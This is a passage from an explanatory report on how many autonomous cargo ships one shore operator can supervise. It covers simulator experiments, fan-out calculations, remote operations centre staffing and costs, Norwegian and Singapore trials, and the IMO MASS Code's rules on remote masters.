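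Supervising only one ship also had drawbacks. The men who did so tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls, and four participants said they could not do the job for more than an hour. Participants' estimates of how many ships one person could safely handle ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, but only three people gave it.

### The NTNU experiment

The strongest comparison so far is a randomised experiment with 32 participants at NTNU, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). Each participant dealt with a handover and then a takeover in a simulator. The researchers varied five factors.

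| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Both had skills that carried over, and neither group excelled over the other |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Number of ships | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | With or without | Worse without |

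Going from one ship to three made performance worse, which is more direct evidence than the ratings from Leiden. The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not how large it was, so the size of the decline is unclear. The experiment also cannot establish the most ships one person can supervise, since nobody supervised two ships or six.

Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If the design was balanced, each comparison set 16 people against 16, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about one standard deviation. This matters most for the comparison between gamers and navigators, where the experiment might well have missed a moderate difference in either direction. About four people would have faced the combination that should worry a centre most, three ships with 20 seconds to act and no decision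 support. Because the handover always came first, practice could explain part of any difference between handovers and takeovers.

Both time limits were tight. In the earlier calculation for the *Alder*, the operator had at least two minutes after a late alarm and at least eight after an early one. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that taking over would require more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, and a survey of merchant shipping that suggests it would take minutes. Many people given 20 seconds would have had to act before they fully understood what was happening. The NTNU result therefore applies more readily to a harbour or a narrow channel than to the open ocean. The finding on boredom is also limited, because half an hour of monitoring is a small part of a working shift.

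Samples this small can reveal problems, but they cannot show that an arrangement is safe. If five operators all respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 32 operators, it could still be 9%, or about one serious alarm in eleven, which would be unacceptable in a working centre.

Trials on real ships have started since then. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the Norwegian operator Massterly received approval to run one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator that October, then began a trial with three in early 2026. The three ships, the *Yara Birkeland* and two that carry goods for the grocery company ASKO, all still had bridge crews, and the project moves engineering oversight ashore, not collision avoidance. The person ashore said that dialogue with the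 crews makes the arrangement work. The trial provides useful experience with alarms and procedures, but it doesn't show that one person could supervise three ships without crews.

### Calculating the number

Robotics researchers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising fleets of drones, describes the usual measure, called "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University introduced it in 2003. In its simplest form,

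$$F = \frac{A}{I}$$

where *A* is the activity time, measured from the start of one interaction with a machine to the start of the next, and *I* is the interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on the machine each time. With *N* for the time the machine can safely be left alone, so that *A* = *N* + *I*, the same formula is

$$F = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

The 1 is the machine that the operator is dealing with at the moment.

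Suppose that each ship in the *Alder*'s fleet calls its operator once every four hours and needs ten minutes of attention. Then *A* is 240 minutes, *I* is 10, and one operator could supervise 24 ships. This is clearly too many, because the operator would have to work the whole shift without a pause, and each ship would have to call just as the operator finished with the previous one.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later added waiting time, *W*:

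$$F = \frac{N}{I + W} + 1$$

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to reorient after switching, or has not noticed that it needs help. In a 2008 study of simulated drones, including these delays cut the estimated number one operator could supervise by up to 67%. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, as autonomous ships do, the estimate fell by 36%, mainly because of lost situation awareness.

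In the example, an average wait of five minutes per call reduces the number of ships one operator can supervise from 24 to 16, and a wait of ten minutes reduces it to 12. These figures are still averages, and a ship may hit something while it waits for the operator, whereas a drone may only lose a few minutes circling. For ships, the operator's average workload therefore matters less than how often a second ship calls while the first still needs attention.

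### When two ships call at once

If the ships call independently of one another, each of the others has a one-in-24 chance of calling during any ten-minute intervention. With *n* ships, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{I}{A}\right)^{n-1}$$

| Ships per operator | Share of time spent on calls | Chance that another ship calls during an intervention |
|---|---|---|
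| 3 | 13% | 8% |
| 6 | 25% | 19% |
| 10 | 42% | 32% |
| 24 | 100% | 62% |

An operator supervising six ships gets about 12 calls in an eight-hour shift. Handling them takes only a quarter of the shift, but about twice per shift a second ship will call before the operator has finished with the first.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how long the second ship can wait. In the earlier example of a ship approaching head-on, the *Alder*'s operator had eight minutes after an early alarm and needed about four to respond, so the response could start up to about four minutes late. An operator who had begun a ten-minute intervention on another ship less than six minutes before the alarm, and finished it first, would start too late. The chance of that for each such alarm is about 12% with six ships and about 5% with three.

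Most calls would be less urgent than an oncoming ship, and a sensible operator would leave a minor engine fault to deal with a possible collision. But the operator has to look at the second ship to learn that its call is more urgent. Dropping a task halfway is also risky, as the Leiden participants found when they left ships in manual control.

These results depend on how often ships call the operator, and the four-hour interval is an invented figure. If each ship called every 30 minutes, three ships would take up all of the operator's time, and the chance of a second call during any intervention would be 56%. One operator could not keep up with six ships. The formula therefore gives a limit of 24 ships or three, depending on the traffic and the quality of the software. An owner who proposes a ratio of ships to operators should have to show how often its ships call, and from which waters.

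### Why calls come together

The calculation above is optimistic because it treats the calls as independent. One operator's ships often have a lot in common, so what makes one call may make the others call too.

- Fog can cover several ships in the same sea area within an hour. It makes the cameras less useful, and different collision rules apply when ships cannot see one another.
- Ships bound for the same port may reach the busy approaches together, especially if they are waiting for the same tide. Porathe expects dense traffic to occupy a remote operator almost completely, as it does an officer on the bridge.
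- Ships running the same software share its faults. If an update causes one of them to mistake a type of fishing buoy for a boat, the others will make the same mistake.
- One satellite or one network failure ashore can cut the links to the whole fleet. When the connection returns, the operator has to find out what every ship has been doing.

Engineers call the last two common-cause failures. The *Viking Sky* could probably have managed without one of its four generators, but Porathe notes that nobody had expected all four to shut down together. Six ships with the same software and the same satellite supplier could also fail together.

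Simultaneous calls can severely affect the operator even if the average number of calls does not change. If six ships each call once in four hours and each call takes 10 minutes, they produce an hour's work, or 25% of the operator's time. If all six call at the same moment, the total work is the same, but the last ship waits 50 minutes. If fog raises the rate to one call per ship every 30 minutes, the six ships need two operators working without a break.

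A centre can reduce some of this clustering by giving each operator ships in different seas. Fog off Newfoundland would then affect one ship for each of several operators instead of six ships for one operator. Mixing the regions might also make carry-over less likely, because the ships' surroundings would look less alike. But each operator would have to keep up with the weather and traffic in six places, and mixing regions wouldn't reduce clustering caused by shared software. The relief operator in MUNIN's plan would help if one of the five operators was overloaded, but not if all five were.

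### Would better software raise the number?

Software can raise the number of ships one person can supervise by making ships call less often, by shortening each call, or by keeping a ship safe while it waits. The gain from fewer calls is easy to overestimate. Halving the calls would double simple fan-out from 24 ships to 48, but the software will solve the easy problems first. If the remaining calls come every eight hours and take 20 minutes each, fan-out returns to 24, and the operator handles harder cases with less practice.

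How long each call takes depends largely on the workstation, and current workstations could be much better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing interfaces are barely adequate for monitoring even one uncrewed vessel. The Leiden participants asked for simple features, such as one click that switches every screen to the same ship, a warning when another vessel gets too close, and a reminder when they had not looked at a ship for a while. The decision support in the NTNU experiment also helped.

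Using more of the senses might also help. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people supervising autonomous ground and aerial vehicles through hazards. Touch cues, alone or combined with visual ones, improved participants' overall situation awareness compared with visual cues alone, without increasing their workload. However, the study measured awareness by questionnaire. In Leiden, similar ratings did not match how far ships stayed from danger, so a centre should look for evidence of fewer missed alarms before installing touch alerts.

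Christensen and colleagues worked on keeping the ship safe while it waits. Ordinary collision-avoidance software deals with positions and speeds, and it may not know that a diver's flag means people in the water or that a burning boat is dangerous to approach. Their system, *Semantic Lookout*, uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and describe them in words. It works in stages:

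1. A fast monitor compares the camera image with the vessel's previous experience and raises an alert if something is unusual.
2. Other software marks the water in the image, generates short paths and discards those that would leave the water.
3. The vision-language model sees the remaining paths, numbered on the image, and picks one cautious option. It can also choose to hold position.
4. The vessel follows that path until the operator takes over with a joystick, which overrides the software immediately. The system never changes the overall voyage plan.

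The researchers tested several models on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in less than ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. Their choices matched people's judgements more often than those of simple geometric rules, such as keeping course or heading for the clearest water, and kept the vessel further from fires. In a live harbour run, the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator taking control.

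This addresses the right problem, since the harm from a second call comes from what the ship does before anyone answers. A busy operator matters much less if the ship can look after itself for ten minutes. It is uncertain how far the result applies to larger ships. The test vessel could hold its position with thrusters, a good response to many surprises in a harbour, but a loaded bulk carrier cannot. Cameras also work poorly in fog, when several ships are most likely to need help at once. And if the ships all use the same model, it may make the same mistake on each of them when they encounter the same unusual scene.

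The researchers tested one vessel at a time and do not claim to have shown that one person can supervise several. They present the system as a step towards that, and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. The Massterly trial was not such a demonstration, because its ships had crews. A test with several ships and one operator is still needed, even if the vision-language model improves.

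Such a test would have to run for full shifts, include events that affect several ships together, and count late and missed interventions instead of asking operators how they felt. It would also have to be much larger than any test so far. Detecting a rise in failures from 5% with one ship to 10% with three takes roughly 435 interventions in each condition, and the NTNU experiment had 64 in total.

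## How is a remote operations centre organised?

An operator who supervises several ships needs someone to call when one gets into trouble, someone who understands engines, and someone to cover the desk for the other 16 hours of the day. Two European designs set out these roles, one from MUNIN and the other from CMOROC, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA).

### The MUNIN design

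In *Control centre for unmanned ships*, Rødseth (2014) assumed about 100 ships per centre, so a full-sized centre would have about three of MUNIN's 30-ship groups. In each group, a supervisor divides the work among the five operators and their relief, and calls in the captain or the engineer when needed. The engineer also plans the ships' maintenance. The captain heads the group, and MacKinnon and colleagues assumed that the captain would be legally responsible for all its ships, like the captain of a conventional ship.

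In one of the project's scenarios, a fuel injection pump starts to fail. The operator acknowledges the warning and calls in the engineer and the captain. The engineer analyses the fault, plans the repair and makes a recommendation to the captain, who decides what to do. The operator then sends the order to the ship. On a crewed ship, the chief engineer and the master would deal with the fault in much the same way, but MUNIN's captain is also responsible for 29 other ships and may know little about this one. The operator therefore has to brief the captain and engineer on what has happened.

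*Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre* (Barthelsson and Sagefjord, 2017) compared MUNIN with two other projects of the time that organised the work differently. In ReVolt, a concept for short coastal routes in Norway, nobody ashore would monitor the ships, although the ships would still need remote control as a backup. In AAWA, operators would have a few ships each and probably more responsibility for them than in MUNIN, because the project did not treat a separate situation room as a priority.

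### The CMOROC design

In *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) based their design on tasks instead of the number of ships. They used interviews, workshops and ship visits to list what officers do on a ferry, a bulk carrier and a feeder (a small container ship on short routes), then sorted the tasks by how much concentration each takes. They concluded that nobody can berth one ship and monitor others at the same time, so their design gives these tasks to different people.

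| Task | MUNIN | CMOROC |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the ships | Operator | Remote navigator |
| Steer a ship from ashore | Captain and operator, in a situation room | Remote senior navigator |
| Share out the work | Supervisor | Remote fleet supervisor |
| Answer for the ships | Captain | Remote fleet supervisor, but the senior engineer for running the machinery |
| Deal with machinery | Engineer | Remote senior engineer and remote engineers |
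| Keep the network and software working | No separate post | Remote system administrator |

Adding a system administrator makes sense, because a ship with nobody aboard depends on its data link almost as much as on its engine. Kongsberg (2022), which builds such centres, showed a simpler division into navigator, engineer and supervisor roles.

Jung and colleagues also merged MUNIN's captain and supervisor into one post. They did not call this post "master" because a fleet supervisor may be responsible for several ships. The MASS Code has since required a human master for every ship, so a centre that adopted their design would have to say which of its staff is each ship's master.

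For each task, the study lists who does it, who is accountable for it, whom they consult and whom they inform. The fleet supervisor is accountable for navigation, cargo, maintenance and emergencies. But the study lists only the engineers and the system administrator for routine running of the propulsion machinery. A navigator about to take the *Alder* into the Dover Strait would want to know if an engineer was adjusting its propulsion. The supervisor and senior navigator become involved once there is a malfunction, but by then the ship may already be in the strait.

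The two designs also differ on training. Jung and colleagues would require an officer's certificate, a 15-week course and another 15 weeks of training on the job before someone could work as a remote navigator or engineer. *Quantitative assessment* (Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues, 2015), which costed the MUNIN design, assumed that centres could hire people who needed no special course. That might be true once the industry is well established. Until then, replacing an operator could take more than half a year.

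### Passing ships between desks

Jung and colleagues suggest assigning sister ships to the same person, because switching between ships with different equipment can cause mistakes. But sister ships are likely to share software faults and may be easier to confuse with one another. Familiarity probably matters more for ferries, which repeat the same crossing many times a day, than for bulk carriers spread across an ocean.

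The designs differ more when one of an operator's ships gets into serious trouble. With MUNIN's situation room, the operator who knows the problem stays with the affected ship, but the relief operator has to take on five unfamiliar ships at once. If a briefing takes two minutes per ship, the last ship won't have a properly informed operator for ten minutes.

Jung and colleagues would instead transfer the troubled ship to an emergency response team at a separate workstation, so that the emergency does not distract the people watching the other ships. This requires one briefing instead of five, but the team starts with less knowledge of the problem. This approach is probably better for a flooded engine room, since the emergency may last for hours and need several specialists. It works badly when a collision is imminent, because an operator with two minutes to act has to change the ship's course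 before handing over control.

A transfer can also help when one team has too much to do. In the system that the research institute SINTEF is developing with Kongsberg Maritime, operators normally see only the most important information about each ship. If a ship has a problem, the screens change to a full view of that ship. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* says that another remote crew takes over responsibility when several ships have problems at once. That crew needs to be free, which is least likely when fog or a satellite failure affects the whole fleet.

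### Passing ships between centres

MacKinnon and colleagues imagined centres around the world taking turns to control a ship, so that each worked only in daylight. The *Alder*'s owner might use Ålesund, Busan and Vancouver, which are roughly eight hours apart. This would spare operators night shifts, when people are more likely to make mistakes, but it would not reduce the number of operators, since someone still has to cover every hour.

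The drawback is that the *Alder* would pass between centres nearly 30 times in one Atlantic crossing. A single centre would change shifts just as often, but there the outgoing operator can point at the screen and stay for ten minutes if something looks odd. Barthelsson and Sagefjord discuss overlapping shifts and operators working in pairs as ways to provide such a check. Operators in different centres would have to conduct the overlap by voice link, and they might never have met.

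The main danger in any transfer of control is that both operators think the other has it. To prevent this, a checklist from Maritime UK, an industry body, requires the team bringing an autonomous craft back aboard or ashore to check communications between the main control centre and a mobile one, and to establish which has control during the recovery. MUNIN had a similar rule for its boarding crews, which required the shore centre to confirm that the pilot was ready before giving up control.

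For the *Alder*, a transfer from Ålesund to Vancouver might go like this:

1. Vancouver receives the ship's live data, and both operators read out its position, course and speed to check that they match.
2. Ålesund explains the nearby traffic, any faults and any orders that the ship has not finished carrying out.
3. Vancouver confirms that it is ready, and the ship starts accepting orders only from there.
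4. Vancouver makes a small change of course. Ålesund keeps watching until the ship has responded.

If the link to Vancouver fails before step 3, Ålesund still has control. A failure during step 3 is more dangerous, so the ship's software needs a rule for which centre's orders to accept if neither has confirmed the change. The operators should also postpone the transfer if another ship is approaching.

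### Staffing a desk around the clock

Staffing one desk around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 a year. Someone who works five days a week covers 260 shifts a year before holidays, so each desk needs at least 4.2 people. Kretschmann and colleagues allowed for holidays, training and absence and arrived at 5.7, or about 192 shifts per person a year. They also found that Swedish vessel traffic centres employed seven people per position.

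One example is a centre for 90 ships, with 15 operators, three backup operators, three supervisors, three engineers and three captains on each shift. Covering those 27 posts around the clock takes 154 people, and 15 planners and administrators work office hours, for a total of 169. At the Swedish ratio, the total would be 204.

This still comes to only about two employees per ship. Kretschmann and colleagues estimated that the centre's staff would cost \$116,000 a year for each ship, while removing the crew would save \$945,000 on wages, travel and food. But a ship with nobody aboard also needs people to repair it in port. They assumed a team of nine for the 120 days a year that a ship spends at berth or waiting, at a cost of \$135,000, which is more than the ship's share of the cost of the centre's staff.

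CMOROC's figures are much less favourable to small fleets. A centre for ships with nobody aboard needs at least four people on every shift: a fleet supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and a system administrator. The senior staff can do the junior officers' work when there is little of it. At 5.7 people per post, the centre would employ 23 people even if it supervised only one ship.

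The study's ferry example needs many more people per ship. Four ferries shuttle between two nearby ports and all berth at about the same time, so each needs its own senior navigator. Adding a spare senior navigator, two people to monitor the ferries, two engineers, a supervisor and a system administrator brings the total to 11 people on duty for four ships. MUNIN's centre had 27 people for 90 ships. Much of the difference arises because the ferries' centre has to handle frequent berthing, whereas a boarding crew handled MUNIN's ships near port. The ferries would still need a trained crew aboard to look after passengers in an emergency.

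Jung and colleagues may have been too optimistic about their six feeders. They assign one person to direct control but allow for two ships to berth at the same time, and by their own rule that person can handle only one. The fleet supervisor, who has the same qualification, could take the other, but would then have no attention left for the rest of the fleet.

### What a reserve costs

Suppose the *Alder*'s owner has six ships and staffs each shift with CMOROC's minimum of four people. An emergency on one ship occupies the senior navigator and the senior engineer, leaving the supervisor to watch the other five alone. If a second ship gets into trouble, no one is free to deal with it.

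To prepare for two emergencies at once, the owner might add a second senior navigator, a second senior engineer and a navigator to watch the remaining ships. The table below compares how those three posts affect this fleet and a group of 30 ships with MUNIN's usual nine posts. The saving is the \$945,000 in crew costs, minus the cost of port maintenance and shore staff. Each shore employee costs about \$61,500, the average in Kretschmann and colleagues' estimate.

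| Ships | Emergencies covered at once | Posts per shift | People employed | Yearly saving per ship | Saving if shore staff cost twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 23 | \$580,000 | \$340,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 40 | \$400,000 | None |
| 30 | 1 | 9 | 51 | \$700,000 | \$600,000 |
| 30 | 2 | 12 | 68 | \$670,000 | \$530,000 |

Preparing for a second emergency reduces the small fleet's saving by about 30%, but the large fleet's by only 5%. Kretschmann and colleagues based shore pay on an international wage scale for seafarers, and people living in Norway would probably cost a good deal more. If shore costs double, as in the last column, an owner of six ships who prepares for two emergencies saves nothing.

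These rough figures are a decade old. They leave out the costs of offices, higher port charges and extra equipment on the ships, and the savings from building ships without living quarters, which could be large. But they suggest that small owners should share a centre or pay a larger one to supervise their ships. They also show why an owner with few ships might be tempted to do without the reserve.

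Extra situation rooms help only if there are captains to staff them. The centre for 90 ships had five situation rooms but only three captains on duty, so no captain would be free for a fourth simultaneous emergency. Equipping the whole centre cost an estimated \$2.1 million, which must be spent again as equipment wears out, while staffing one extra post around the clock costs about \$350,000 a year.

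### Showing that a centre is safe

An owner seeking approval for a centre has to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ship and the centre together are safe enough. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy* project (BOAUT) studied what people ashore could contribute to this argument. Its researchers asked how operators could detect and diagnose a dangerous deviation by an autonomous ship in time for someone to act.

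Judging whether an autonomous ship is behaving correctly is harder than watching for a ship that leaves its planned route, because an autonomous ship is designed to leave the route when it detects a hazard. If the ship turns 20 degrees to the right, it may be correctly avoiding a fishing boat, or it may have mistaken a wave for a boat and be turning towards a real one that it has not detected. The operator sees the same turn in both cases and has to check the ship's surroundings to tell which has happened.

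The centre can prevent an accident only if every step goes well. Suppose, for illustration, that operators notice 95% of dangerous deviations, correctly diagnose 90% of those, and act in time in 90% of the cases they diagnose. They would then prevent about 77% of the resulting accidents. That is a substantial reduction, but nearly a quarter would still happen, and the centre cannot prevent any accidents while the link is down. The safety case would therefore still have to show that the ship's own software rarely makes dangerous mistakes.

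Operators can also interrupt a correct manoeuvre. If one deviation in 100 is dangerous, and operators wrongly intervene in 5% of the safe ones, they will make about five unnecessary interventions for every dangerous deviation. Each could turn a ship back towards the hazard it was avoiding. A trial of a centre therefore has to include many correct manoeuvres as well as faults, and count how often operators interfere with the correct ones.

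Assessors have usually treated the shore centre as part of the ship. Under this approach, connecting a new ship to an existing centre means repeating much of the safety analysis. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards for a generic centre, covering technical failures and human mistakes. Assessors could reuse the entries that still apply and concentrate on what is new about the ship and its connection to the centre.

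They organise the database by hazard category, deriving the categories from a model of what a centre does. They then consider which methods of analysis would find the hazards in each category. A fault tree, for example, starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. This method is better suited to a power cut that disables the screens than to an operator who sends a correct order to the wrong ship, since in the second case no equipment has failed.

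System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks more promising for that kind of problem. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, then ask how each order could be unsafe. An order to slow down might never arrive, arrive too late, go to the wrong ship or stay in force too long. In one literature review that Neurohr and colleagues cite, STPA was the only method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and centre.

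The database is still a concept, and reusing its entries would carry risks. A hazard that one operator can manage while supervising two ships may be unmanageable with six. Each entry would need to record the assumed number of ships, staffing and waters, or an assessor might reuse a conclusion that no longer holds.

Some parts of a certification system already exist. The Norwegian classification society DNV has class labels for remote and autonomous functions in navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each label records how the function works and where people control it. DNV also has a standard for operators' skills. The UK government's *RO Role Descriptor* (2025) sets out initial levels of responsibility for remote operators. Each team still needs to be tested on whether it can deal with its own ships.

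### The Norwegian cargo ships

The best-documented centre for cargo ships is in Horten, Norway. It belongs to Massterly, a company owned jointly by Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. SINTEF reports that the three ships in its supervision trial now sail without a chief engineer aboard, and one chief engineer in the centre oversees all three.

The ratio of one to three applies only to the engineer. On each shift, one engineer ashore replaces three at sea. One of the ships, the electric *Marit*, is designed to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard but carries two people while awaiting final approval. The partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

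A demonstration in the Oslofjord in May 2026 showed how a shore team could manage several ships as one fleet. SINTEF presents it as proof that this is feasible in real conditions, but SINTEF was a partner and coordinated the technical work, so its assessment is not independent. The Norwegian authority's step-by-step approvals are stronger evidence, but they do not yet cover having one navigator responsible for three ships.

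Kongsberg Maritime is taking a similar approach offshore. In its pilot with the vessel *Normand Sentinel*, one of the people who hold the ship in position with its thrusters would work ashore, in a centre run by the company Remota, while other crew stayed aboard.

### Survey vessels with nobody aboard

Survey companies have gone further with much smaller craft. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel belonging to the Norwegian company Reach Subsea, inspects pipelines and other equipment on the seabed. It first sailed without an escort vessel in 2025, after the Norwegian authority demanded extensive reports and risk assessments, according to Kongsberg Maritime.

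There is independent evidence that the vessel was approved. Norway certified it and DNV surveyed it. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) explains how Britain then accepted the certificate for work in UK waters. Both governments were therefore satisfied with the vessel and its procedures, but their approval does not show how many vessels a shore team could run.

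The British agency calls the vessel "fully autonomous", but SINTEF uses it as an example of remote operation. SINTEF argues that cargo ships will need more independence before one crew can oversee several of them. It also says that using the vessel cuts crew requirements by 75%, so the work still takes about a quarter as many people even with nobody aboard.

Another Norwegian company, Nordic USV, controls its vessel *Kuling* from Bergen without a crew or an escort boat. Ocean Autonomy's *Uncrewed maritime operations accelerating rapidly across Norwegian ocean technology sector* reports that the company covered about 10,000 nautical miles without crews in 2026. This is useful experience, but distance alone is weak evidence of safety. How often operators had to intervene, and how many vessels they were watching at the time, would be much better evidence.

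In Singapore, OMS puts the people who control its survey vessels in the same room as the survey specialists and project teams. The company says its master mariners keep watch continuously. The centre has passed an inspection against a recommended practice of the International Marine Contractors Association, a trade body, which gives customers some evidence beyond the company's own claims. MarineLink's report of the opening does not give the number of vessels or of people watching them.

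Fugro, a Dutch survey company, also runs small uncrewed vessels from shore. Ocean Infinity runs several vessels from one centre, according to its executive Haagensen, whose account does not specify how many each operator supervises. In August 2026 Ocean Infinity agreed to work with the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore on trials of remote and autonomous operations. It will share lessons from its own operations, according to the authority's *MPA And Industry Partners Launch Initiatives to Enhance Maritime Safety*. This could eventually produce evidence that a public body has examined, but so far there is only an agreement.

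### Ports, rivers and coasts

Singapore has also opened its port waters to trials of larger ships. The *Elder Leader*, a car carrier belonging to the Japanese company NYK, took part in one in April 2026, according to *Opening Address by Mr Murali Pillai*, a speech at the city's maritime safety week. Shipping Australia's *NYK carries out autonomous car carrier trial with the port at Singapore* reports that the purpose was to check that the ship's navigation system and the port's systems could work together. The trial therefore concerns the link between a ship and a public authority, and does not help an owner decide how many operators to employ.

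Crews may be easier to reduce on river barges, because barges move slowly and are never far from help. The Belgian company Seafar already controls barges from a centre in Antwerp. A barge still needs someone to handle ropes and locks. PLATINA3, a European project on inland shipping, considered the skills needed both in remote control centres and on board.

In 2022, the container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay under mostly automatic control. A shore centre in Chiba monitored the ship and could take over, but a crew was aboard throughout. The trial tested a complete centre in busy waters, but the centre supervised only one ship.

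## Who commands a ship that is run from ashore?

The *Suzaku* and the Norwegian cargo ships all sailed with a captain aboard, so it was clear who was in command. Under the MASS Code, a ship with nobody aboard still has a human master, who may work from shore. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 but left some questions open, including how many ships one master may command and who pays after a collision.

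### Ships inside and outside the Code

The Code applies to cargo ships that come under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, and to the centres that run them. Broadly, these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The Code does not cover passenger ships, warships, high-speed cargo craft or government ships on non-commercial service. Most of the vessels that companies now run without crews, such as the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1*, are too small to be covered. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

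A cargo ship of the right size comes under the Code only if its flag state, the country whose flag it flies, decides that the ordinary rules are impracticable or insufficient. SOLAS and the COLREGs still apply, and an autonomous ship has no privileges over other ships. Nearly every provision uses the word "should", so the Code binds an owner only if the flag state makes compliance a condition of approval or writes the Code into national law.

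### What the master has to do

Under the Code, the master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, whether software, a remote operator or a crew is running it. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. Before taking command, a new master needs enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

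Some decisions belong to the master personally. The navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has checked and approved it. An operator in Ålesund can presumably steer the *Alder* slightly south of some fishing boats without asking, because the ship may deviate from its planned line within set limits. A long detour around a storm would need the master's approval. The master also remains responsible for helping people in distress, even if the ship has no crew to lower a boat.

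The master of a conventional ship sleeps a minute's walk from the bridge, but a remote master may go home at the end of a shift. The remote master should still receive the ship's alerts at all times and be able to intervene when necessary. A telephone at home might be enough for receiving alerts but hardly for intervening. The owner could keep a master on call close to the centre, or change masters with every shift. Changing masters means the person in command is always awake, but it adds three transfers of responsibility a day.

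### When the master has to be aboard

Under the Code, the master should be aboard if anyone else is, so an owner cannot move the captain ashore and leave a few sailors on the ship. The rule would complicate plans like Massterly's to bring captains ashore. Massterly's ships trade within Norway, so the Code need not apply to them, but it could apply to a similar ship crossing to Denmark.

The rule covers "crew or persons on board", which, read literally, includes a harbour pilot, a repair technician or a stowaway. The *Alder* can comply when it arrives at Rotterdam, because a master can board with the harbour team before the pilot does. But if the *Alder* picked up survivors from a sinking yacht in mid-Atlantic, no master could reach the ship for days. Elsewhere in the Code, IMO calls for rescued people to have a way to communicate with the centre, which suggests that the drafters expected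 them to be aboard without a master. The rule needs an exception for such cases.

### One master for several ships

The Code allows each ship only one master at a time but does not limit how many ships a master may command, so MUNIN's captain with 30 ships remains possible in theory.

Other provisions make such an arrangement difficult. A centre needs a separate minimum-staffing document for each ship. If it runs several ships, it also needs an overall watchkeeping plan that every flag state involved must approve. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may reopen the approval. In an emergency, dedicated operators, "including the master", should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

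Suppose one master commands six ships and one of them catches fire. The master has to concentrate on that ship but is still responsible for the other five. Handing those five to a colleague would solve the problem only if the colleague already knew the ships, because the Code does not allow familiarisation to be skipped or shortened. The master could also stay in command of all six and delegate most of the work, but the committee agreed that separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks were not needed at this stage, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

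For now, each flag state sets the limit on ships per master when it approves the staffing. Before allowing a master to command several ships, it ought to ask for the name of the person who will take over the others if one is in trouble.

### The duty to be ready

The master and the remote operators should be able to understand, check and override the software. They should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from it, and have ample time to do so. IMO does not specify how much time is ample. In the earlier example, the *Alder*'s operator needed four minutes, but a late alarm left only two. The owner of such a ship would have to show that late alarms are very rare, or that the ship can keep itself safe until the operator is ready.

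The requirement to be "always" prepared to take over is hard to meet in a centre where one operator supervises six ships, because someone steering one ship through a difficult encounter is not prepared to take over another. A strict flag state could use this provision to require a free operator for every ship likely to need one, while a lenient one could accept a relief operator in the next room.

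The override for the navigation system should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of that system. On the *Alder*, it might be a separate path from the satellite receiver to the steering gear that bypasses the navigation computer. That path would still need a working link to shore, so the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure. Two satellite services that depend on the same ground station would not meet this standard.

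### Is the centre part of the bridge?

STCW requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. A control centre ashore is neither, but the Code allows the flag state to treat it as a location directly associated with the bridge or, for engineers, as part of the machinery space. STCW's watchkeeping rules can then apply to people ashore.

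One delegation at the May session objected that the provision should not change mandatory requirements, such as those for bridge watches, and that nobody yet had enough experience with shore centres to decide the question. According to IMO, the working group kept the provision anyway.

The objection is fair. An officer in a chartroom is a few steps from the windows and does not lose contact with the ship when a satellite link fails. A voluntary code also cannot amend a treaty, so another government could reasonably refuse to accept that a room in Norway is part of a ship off its coast. However, the provision gives flag states a way to approve ships now, without waiting years for a new treaty text.

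### Seagoing officers or a new profession?

The Code's provisions on qualifications are hard to reconcile. Under one paragraph, the flag state "may" consider STCW standards for posts in the centre. Two others call for remote operators to be qualified to at least the level that STCW requires, with additional training in remote operations. The most natural reading is that operators must reach the STCW level, but the flag state can decide how, either by insisting on a seagoing officer's certificate or by accepting a new shore qualification that it considers equivalent.

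The practical difference is mostly time at sea. Under STCW, a trainee normally needs at least 12 months of approved sea service for a first certificate as a watch officer. Commanding a large ship takes another 36 months as an officer, or 24 if at least 12 of those are served as chief mate. A separate shore profession could replace much of this with simulator training and supervised shifts in a control centre.

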